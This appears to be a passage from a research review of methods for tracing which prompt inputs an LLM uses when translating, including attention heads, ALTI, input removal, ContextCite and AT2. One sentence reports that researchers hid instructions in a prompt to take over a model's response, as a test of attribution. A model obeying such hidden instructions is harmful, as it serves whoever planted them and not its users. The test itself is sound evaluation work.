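The shift in answers shows that these heads affect which text the model uses. It is weaker evidence for what the researchers call "cross-lingual attention transfer". They illustrated the change with the words that each layer's activations favoured, which doesn't measure attention to the two texts. Disabling Hindi heads also makes the model worse at Hindi, so the model may still have attended to the Hindi text but understood less of it. Strengthening the Chinese heads avoids this problem. A shift of 10 or 12 points leaves most answers unchanged, so language-specific heads are at most one influence on the choice.

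### Copying develops before translation

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints during training. They tested each checkpoint on translating single words in 72 directions, after five examples, and on simply repeating a word.

The model learned to repeat words first, and succeeded at this 94% of the time after 9.5 billion tokens of training text. In the translation task, it copied far too often. At first it mostly copied a word from one of the examples, and these copies made up a third of its outputs after 6.7 billion tokens. Later it more often copied the word it was supposed to translate. Together, the two kinds of copies reached 56% of outputs.

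The model first correctly translated words that share no tokens with their translations after around 11 billion tokens of training, and copying errors then declined for the rest of training. Words that shared some tokens with their translations were easier, and the model translated them correctly sooner. Shared spelling could also cause errors. For the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken"), the model produced the French *irréparable* ("irreparable"), copying *irr* and then completing a French word with the wrong meaning.

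Copying and translation were also partly separable in the finished model. Halving the matrices that produce the value vectors in the first three layers reduced copying but lowered translation accuracy by less than four points, with most of the loss on words where a copy was correct. Doubling them almost tripled copying. These tests changed whole layers, so they don't identify the heads responsible. The model was far from fully trained, with a final translation accuracy of 32%.

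Two of the other studies followed heads through training. Feucht and colleagues found that some of the top concept-copying heads in OLMo-2-7B had first been token-copying heads, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Liu, Han and colleagues found that the number of token alignment heads rose quickly early in training, levelled off and later fell.

Körner and colleagues found that a model has to learn which word to copy as well as how to copy. In Mufu, the smallest PaLM 2 student needed additional training to benefit from the auxiliary translations, but this is not clear evidence against copying. The training may have made the student better at choosing what to copy as well as at matching meanings.

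### Reading separate heads in a prompt with auxiliary translations

Examining attention heads separately could make the Mufu examples more informative. Before the model generates *Keupulôh*, a researcher could check whether token-copying heads attend to the first token of *Kesepuluh* and whether concept-copying heads attend to its last. If the model aligns words by meaning, concept-copying heads should attend to the ends of the Bengali and Burmese words for "at least" when it generates the Mizo word *berah*. If mainly token-copying heads attended to those words, the attention would be poor evidence that the model had matched their meaning.

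The researcher should choose the heads on separate data to avoid a circular result. These data should still resemble the prompt, as in *AlignAtt4LLM*, which chooses its heads using the exact prompt layout of the finished system. With a Mufu prompt, an output word can have a counterpart in the English, the draft and each auxiliary translation, so a head would need a separate alignment score for each input.

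Low-resource languages make this harder. Lasnier and colleagues found that the heads they studied behaved less consistently for Wolof, a West African language that Gemma translates poorly, so heads chosen on French or Chinese may not behave the same way in Acehnese. Alignment scores also need word alignments, which researchers now often get from a language model. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared two such aligners for a related kind of head. Both aligners gave the same top 15 heads for English, and 13 of the top 15 matched for Chinese. However, English and Chinese are not hard cases, and two aligners can make the same mistake.

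A head that copies on separate data may still have done nothing in the prompt being studied. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a suitable test for heads that appear to copy names. The test replaces the value at the position a head attends to with the value for a different name. The head is copying content if its contribution changes to match the new name. If the contribution stays the same, the head may only be detecting that a name has occurred twice.

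For *Keupulôh*, the researcher could keep the attention weights fixed and replace the value vectors at *Kesepuluh* with those of another Indonesian ordinal, such as *keempat*, "fourth", after matching up their tokens. Doing this first in only the token-copying heads and then in only the concept-copying heads would show which group affects the output. If the concept-copying heads supplied the meaning, replacing their value vectors should make the model more likely to write an Acehnese word for "fourth". If the token-copying heads supplied the start of the word, the effect should depend on how the replacement is spelled, so the test would need ordinals that begin differently.

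A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the model could still use the Javanese *Sepuluh* or the English "Tenth" through other heads. Mąka and colleagues also found "general-purpose" heads that improved translation when they attended to several different kinds of cue. Disabling such a head could change the output for reasons unrelated to copying, so the researcher should also make the same changes at an unrelated word and in the same number of randomly chosen heads.

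## Planting, removing and altering an auxiliary input

Researchers can also change the prompt instead of the model. They can plant an input that would be easy to recognise in the output, remove an input, or alter one word in an input. These changes don't require access to the model's internal values, so they work on commercial models such as GPT-4o. They can also show whether attention weights or ALTI point to the right input.

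### A planted translation

In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave models five example sentences with translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. They studied Llama 2, TowerBase, TowerInstruct and Tower-Mono, which is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual but not parallel text. They used ALTI to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to more than 1,000 translations in each direction for English-German and English-Russian.

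In Llama 2 and Tower-Mono, the two models not trained on parallel text, the first example contributed more than any other example in over 95% of the samples. With five examples, this would happen by chance in 20% of samples. The Tower models trained on parallel text showed this bias toward the first example slightly less often. The researchers shuffled the examples, so the first was no more relevant on average than the last, and a second shuffle gave similar results.

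The models may rely more on the first example, or ALTI may overestimate its contribution, since the method tends to score early tokens too high in decoder-only models. To check, Zaranis and colleagues put a one-line instruction before the examples. The instruction contributed much less than the examples, so being first is not enough to get a high score. But this check isn't decisive, because they add up contributions over tokens and a short instruction has fewer tokens than most examples. They also found that the source sentence of each example contributed more than its translation. ALTI's bias would produce the same result, because the source sentence always comes first.

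In another test, the researchers replaced the fifth example with the test sentence and its translation. Copying that translation was now the easiest way to complete the task, so they expected the fifth example to contribute more than the first. The bias towards the first example shrank considerably, especially in TowerBase and TowerInstruct, though the size of the drop appears only in a chart. In Llama 2 and Tower-Mono, the first example still contributed the most far more often than chance. The researchers suggest that the model also uses the first example to identify which languages and format to use.

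The paper doesn't report how often the models reproduced the planted translation. If Llama 2 copied it, ALTI credited the wrong example, but if Llama 2 translated the sentence without using it, ALTI may have been right.

### Why a known copy tests the method

Normally nobody knows which input a word came from, so a surprising attribution could be a discovery or a mistake. A known copy gives a correct answer to check the method against. For example, if the model has certainly copied a word from the fifth example and the method points to the first, the method is wrong.

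To be certain that the model copied the planted text, the researcher has to confirm that the output matches it and that the model writes something else without it. A good translation of an ordinary German sentence is a poor choice for this test, because the model might have produced it anyway. A translation with a changed name or an odd phrase would be better.

Zaranis and colleagues also found accidental copies. In one German–English case, TowerBase copied the translation from the first example word for word instead of translating the source sentence. The source sentence contributed only about 25% as much as the German side of that example, and its contribution fell as the output grew. Llama 2 translated the same sentence correctly and showed its usual pattern of contributions.

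ALTI therefore identified the right example, but the first example usually contributes most anyway. Also, the German side's contribution rose steeply, although the model had reproduced the English side. The model may have used the German while copying, or ALTI may have attributed information from later tokens to early ones. This case supports using ALTI to detect that something is wrong, but not to find the exact text a model copied.

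Low source contributions also helped identify hallucinations, meaning translations unrelated to the source. A randomly chosen hallucination had a lower source contribution than a randomly chosen other translation 97% of the time for TowerBase from German to English and 89% from English to Russian. For Llama 2 from English to Russian, this happened 52% of the time, barely better than chance. TowerBase's hallucinations, unlike Llama 2's, were usually copies of an example. There were only 11 and 10 hallucinations in the two TowerBase tests and 23 in the Llama 2 test. The copies were also whole sentences, which are much easier to detect than a single copied word.

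No one seems to have directly replicated the planted-copy test. The closest later work, *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), applies a different attribution method to prompts with guidelines and four examples, but does not plant a copy. The source sentence always contributed most, so the researchers left it out when they compared the other parts of the prompt.

The same test would work for attention weights. A researcher could replace the Malay text in a Mufu prompt with a finished Acehnese translation that has one altered name. If the model reproduced the altered name, that text's share of attention should rise. Moving the text to other places in the prompt would show whether the result depended on position.

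### Removing an input

Input ablation means removing an input to see what changes. The researcher can let the model write a new translation, or force the original one and measure how much less likely it has become. For an output y, a prompt x and an input s, the drop is

log P(y | x) − log P(y | x without s)

If removing the Indonesian translation lowered the probability of *Keupulôh* from 0.8 to 0.2, the natural log of the probability would drop by 1.39. If the probability stayed the same, the drop would be zero.

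A drop of zero after removing an input doesn't show that the model ignored it, because another input may contain the same word. The researcher has to remove both inputs together to see whether the model needs at least one of them.

Forcing the original translation can also hide the effect of removing an input. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on a birth date in the prompt, but removing that date may not affect the second sentence, because the first still gives the year. The same can happen when a translation repeats a name, so the researcher should measure the drop at the first token of the name's first mention.

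Deleting an input also shortens the prompt and shifts everything after it. This is a particular problem for a Mufu model, which is always trained with the same number of translations. A drop in translation quality could come from the unfamiliar layout rather than the missing words. Leaving the text in place but stopping every head from attending to it keeps the other tokens in their positions, though the model wasn't trained with such gaps either.

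Replacing the input with meaningless filler can harm translation quality more than deleting it. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) gave models earlier sentences from the same document, with their translations, before the sentence to translate. They compared this context with sentences from another document and with random tokens. The table gives Llama 2 7B's English-to-German scores on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality.

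| Text before the sentence | COMET |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0 |
| Earlier sentences from the same document | 81.2 |
| Sentences from another document | 79.8 |
| Random tokens | 42.6 |

The earlier sentences add 2.2 points compared with no context. They seem to add 38.6 points compared with random tokens, but nearly all of that difference comes from the random tokens lowering the score. When the prompt stated more clearly which sentence to translate, the score with random tokens was 77.9. Fluent but unrelated text is therefore a safer replacement, although a model could still mistakenly use its content.

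### Adding translations in other languages

In *Contextual Cues in Machine Translation*, Shahnazaryan, Simianer and Wuebker (2025) asked GPT-4o to translate English sentences into Portuguese, with and without a translation of each sentence in another language. The table gives the results on FLORES+, a general test set.

| Added translation | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 90.6 |
| Spanish, by a person | 34.5 | 88.6 |
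| Italian, by a person | 38.5 | 89.1 |
| French, by a person | 43.6 | 89.7 |
| Russian, by a person | 46.7 | 90.0 |
| German, by a person | 48.3 | 90.3 |
| Spanish, by GPT-4o | 48.8 | 90.2 |

Adding the Spanish translation reduced BLEU by a third but COMET by only two points. COMET depends more on meaning than BLEU does, so the model seems to have kept the meaning and changed the wording. In one sentence about the Vatican, the Portuguese reference begins *Todos os cidadãos* ("all the citizens"). The Spanish translator had written *La totalidad de los ciudadanos*, and GPT-4o wrote *A totalidade dos cidadãos*. When the added Spanish was GPT-4o's own, more literal translation, the output matched the reference.

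The Romance languages changed the wording most, which fits form transfer, but the human Spanish translations may also have been freer than the others. Shahnazaryan and colleagues ran a separate translation system from each language alone, which allows a check. It scored 39.7 BLEU from French and 37.3 from German, so the two texts led to wording about equally close to the reference. Yet adding French to the English lowered GPT-4o's score by 7.9 points, while adding German lowered it by only 3.2. Relatedness therefore probably matters too, although the comparison involves two different systems.

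The Russian translation influenced the wording of the Portuguese output, even though it contained no Portuguese words to copy. For a sentence about curry, the Russian text began with a phrase meaning "depending on the content of liquid". GPT-4o began its translation with *Dependendo do conteúdo de líquido*, whereas the reference ends with *dependendo da quantidade de líquido*. The model must have taken the word order and the choice of noun from the structure and meaning of the Russian.

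Another example shows why a removal test can't identify where a string came from. The researchers made up this example to illustrate a pattern in confidential data. Without an added translation, GPT-4o translated the technical name "Vortex Chain" as *Cadeia Vortex*. When the prompt included a Russian text that left the name in English, GPT-4o did too. The Russian text changed the output, but the model could have copied the name from the English source after the Russian showed that the name should stay in English.

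When the source was Chinese, adding translations raised BLEU. On FLORES+ it rose from 26.5 to 27.9 with Spanish and to 37.6 with Spanish and French. On COVID-19 texts it rose from 29.5 to 44.4 with Spanish alone. All the test sentences were originally English, so the Spanish and Chinese were both translations, and GPT-4o may have translated mainly from the Spanish. Consistent with this, adding the Spanish on FLORES+ lowered the score from a version of COMET that compares the output with the source instead of a reference, from 83.6 to 79.7.

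### Related languages and the Manchu dictionary

In *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?*, Ramasethu, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied the idea behind Mufu without further training. They translated English into Konkani, an Indian language, using Marathi, and into Tunisian Arabic using Modern Standard Arabic. Each prompt could also contain similar example sentences. To isolate the effect of the related language, they ran the same prompts without it.

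With the best number of examples for each condition, adding Marathi raised the Hermes model's score from 29.6 to 30.3 on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. It lowered TowerInstruct's score from 21.3 to 17.7. No reported significance test showed a reliable benefit for either language.

These results are hard to interpret because the tables disagree. In the main results, Hermes with no examples scores 1.3 without Marathi and 24.9 with it, but the significance test gives a difference of only 0.2. With one example, the main results show a gain of 6.7 points and the test shows a loss of 0.9. The study therefore provides little evidence either way about models without further training. After a small amount of further training, Hermes scores 36.6 without Marathi and 40.2 with it. That agrees with Lim and colleagues' finding that training affects how much a model gains from related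 languages, but Ramasethu and colleagues describe their training experiments as limited.

In the Manchu study, Pei and colleagues added resources one after another and kept the best version of each before testing the next. This saves many runs, but it measures the effect of each resource only when added to the earlier ones. The example sentences came from a dictionary, so they may repeat information that the dictionary entries already supplied, and they might have helped more in a prompt without those entries.

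Comparing different sets of examples is more informative. Adding ten random sentence pairs raised BLEU only from 7.55 to 7.66, while adding ten pairs similar to the input raised it to 8.84. Both prompts had the same layout and number of examples, so most of the gain must have come from the content of the similar sentences. This still doesn't show whether GPT-4o copied phrases from them or used them to understand the Manchu.

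A change in quality is also a poor measure of influence. *Please Translate Again* (2025) compares translations written with and without a preliminary step that breaks down the task. Language models acting as judges attributed many of the differences to this step, but it hardly improved the translations overall. An auxiliary input could likewise change many words, some for the better and some for the worse, without changing the average score.

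### ContextCite and random removals

Removing one input at a time misses cases where inputs replace each other, and testing every combination becomes impossible when there are many. ContextCite samples the combinations instead. It divides the prompt's context into sources, usually sentences, and keeps or removes each at random with equal probability. For each shortened prompt, it computes the probability p of the model's original response and converts it to

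log(p / (1 − p))

which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to predict with a linear formula. It then fits the formula

b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i. The fitting method, called LASSO, sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. This reduces the number of runs. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

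Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the response became. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including averaged attention. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. An attention share that works for one model may therefore fail for another, and Lim and colleagues did not check whether it works for any of their models.

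ContextCite has also passed a test much like the planted copy. The researchers hid instructions in the context to try to take control of the response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

Its linear formula has trouble with redundant inputs, as its developers point out. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.90 if the prompt contains the draft, the Indonesian translation or both, and 0.10 if it contains neither. An ordinary linear fit to all four cases gives both inputs the same positive weight and makes these predictions:

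| Inputs present | Actual probability | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Draft only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Indonesian only | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The equal weights are more useful than the zeros from removing one input at a time, but they wrongly imply that the name becomes less likely when either input alone is missing. The researcher can detect this error by holding back some removals and checking the weights' predictions against the results.

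A Mufu prompt with a draft and five auxiliary translations has only 64 combinations of inputs to keep or remove, provided the English sentence always stays. A researcher could run them all and see which inputs can substitute for each other. ContextCite is more useful for individual words because there are many more of them, but its developers found its predictions less accurate at that level. Using a smaller model as a stand-in would save time, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller stand-ins give less faithful results.

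### Learning which attention heads predict removal effects

AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced, uses removals to learn how much each attention head should count. The score of source s is

Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ aₗₕ(s)

where aₗₕ(s) is the attention share that head h in layer l gives to s, averaged over the output tokens, and θₗₕ is the learned coefficient of that head. If all the coefficients are equal, the formula ranks the sources by ordinary averaged attention.

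In the earlier example with two heads, head A gave 0.70 of its attention to the Indonesian translation and 0.15 to the draft, while head B gave them 0.05 and 0.65. If the results of removing inputs justified a coefficient of 1 for head A and only 0.1 for head B, the Indonesian would score 0.705 and the draft 0.215. With the coefficients reversed, the Indonesian would score 0.12 and the draft 0.665. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on which head better predicts the effect of removing an input.

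To learn the coefficients for one model, the researchers used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or 64,000 runs. They removed tokens by blocking attention to them rather than deleting them. Once the coefficients are learned, AT2 can score a new response without more removals, in less than half the time it takes to run the model once.

AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removals better than averaged attention or gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate formula to many removals for each response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly. Attention weights therefore contain a lot of information about which inputs matter, but averaging over all heads can hide it. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself.

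The tests covered summaries, answers to questions and the reasoning that models write before they answer, but not translation. AT2 also adds up the scores of separate inputs, so redundancy remains a problem. Like other removal tests, it doesn't show whether the model copied a string or only matched its meaning.

### String overlap

The researcher has to look at the output to find out whether the model reproduced the form of a word. The simplest measure is the share of output words that also occur in the auxiliary input. Character-based scores such as chrF can also detect words whose spelling has changed slightly. Neither measure works across different scripts unless the researcher first transliterates the texts into the same script.

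Ramasethu and colleagues used chrF to compare each output with the related-language translation in its prompt. With two examples in the prompt, the overlap with Marathi was 27.5 for Hermes and 8.7 for TowerInstruct. They called these scores low and concluded that the models did not just copy or lightly edit the Marathi.

However, the same outputs scored only 27.6 and 8.9 on chrF++ against the correct Konkani translations. The two scores differ slightly, but they suggest the outputs resembled the Marathi about as much as they did the Konkani. TowerInstruct's low overlap may simply reflect poor output. A low score for the whole sentence also can't rule out that the model copied a few words.

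The missing comparison is the overlap between the Marathi text and the output that the model writes without it. As with the Twi dictionary terms, some matches will occur even without the auxiliary input, so a better measure is

overlap(output with the input) − overlap(output without the input)

where both terms compare the output with the same auxiliary text. Suppose a ten-word Catalan translation shares six words with the Spanish translation in its prompt. If the model shares five words with the Spanish even when the prompt leaves it out, only one word is in question. The other five could be cognates such as *doctora*.

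This difference can still exaggerate copying. If the Spanish helps the model write better Catalan, the new output may share more words with the Spanish because correct Catalan has many words in common with it. Comparing the Spanish with a human Catalan translation shows how much overlap to expect. Words that match the Spanish but are wrong in Catalan are much stronger evidence of copying.

### A proposed test for *Keupulôh*

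No published study seems to have run the following proposed test on Mufu. The test changes the meaning of one word in the inputs and checks which word the model writes instead.

In the nearest precedent, Mohammed and Niculae replaced the noun a pronoun referred to with a noun of another gender. In nine language models, the share of correctly generated pronouns fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in German and by 7 to 11 in French. The pronouns therefore depended partly on the original noun. Counting how often the pronoun took the gender of the new noun would show more directly that the model had used that noun.

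For *Keupulôh*, the researcher would start with the original Mufu prompt and make sure that Gemma 2B still writes the word. The changes would then be:

1. Change only the Indonesian *Kesepuluh* ("tenth") to *Kesebelas* ("eleventh").
2. Change all the matching auxiliary words together, so that the Javanese has *Sewelas*, the Minangkabau *ka-11* and the draft "Eleventh".
3. Restore the auxiliary inputs and change only "Tenth" in the English sentence to "Eleventh".
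4. Change the word in every input, as a control.

| Inputs changed | Output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | *Kesebelas* | Verbatim copying from the Indonesian |
| Indonesian | A new word spelled much like *Kesebelas* | Form transfer from the Indonesian |
| Indonesian | An Acehnese word for "eleventh" with a clearly different form | Semantic alignment with the Indonesian |
| Indonesian | A different Acehnese word for "tenth" | The form came from the Indonesian and the meaning from elsewhere |
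| Indonesian | *Keupulôh* | The other inputs or the model's own knowledge are enough |
| All auxiliary inputs | "Eleventh", but only after this change | The auxiliary inputs are redundant |
| All auxiliary inputs | *Keupulôh* | The English and the model's knowledge of Acehnese are enough |
| English | "Eleventh" | The English determines the meaning |
| English | *Keupulôh* | The auxiliary inputs outweigh the English |
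| Every input | *Keupulôh* or nonsense | The model can't reliably write "eleventh" here |

The last row is important because the other results mean little if the model can't write "eleventh". An unchanged *Keupulôh* after the first step is also ambiguous, because the model may have used *Kesepuluh* in the original prompt but rejected *Kesebelas* as a mistake. The prompt includes a warning that the translations may contain errors, and the altered Indonesian contradicts every other text that has the number.

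The swap changes spelling and meaning together, and Acehnese and Indonesian number words can look alike, so two further changes would help to separate the effects of spelling and meaning. Replacing *Kesepuluh* with *ke-10* keeps the meaning but removes most of the letters. Replacing it with an invented misspelling such as *Kesepumuh* changes the letters, while the other inputs still make the meaning clear. If the model then wrote *Keupumôh*, it would almost certainly have taken the form from the Indonesian.

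A swap may also shift the probabilities without changing the word that the model writes. The researcher should therefore force the same translation up to *Italia* and measure

log P(*Keupulôh*) − log P("eleventh" in Acehnese)

with spellings that an Acehnese speaker has approved. Comparing two words is more informative than following one, because a disturbed prompt can make every sensible word less likely. Mąka and colleagues found a similar advantage when they used gradients to look for helpful heads in EuroLLM 1.7B. Average precision was only 0.005 when they used the probability of the right word alone, but 0.54 when they used its lead over the best wrong word.

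To learn how the model usually behaves, the researcher would need to swap several hundred numbers, names and technical terms, chosen without looking at the attention weights. As a control, they should also replace an unrelated word in each Indonesian translation. They could then compare the results with the attention weights from the unaltered prompts. If swapping strongly attended words changed the matching output words no more often than swapping weakly attended ones, the weights would be a poor guide to what the model uses.
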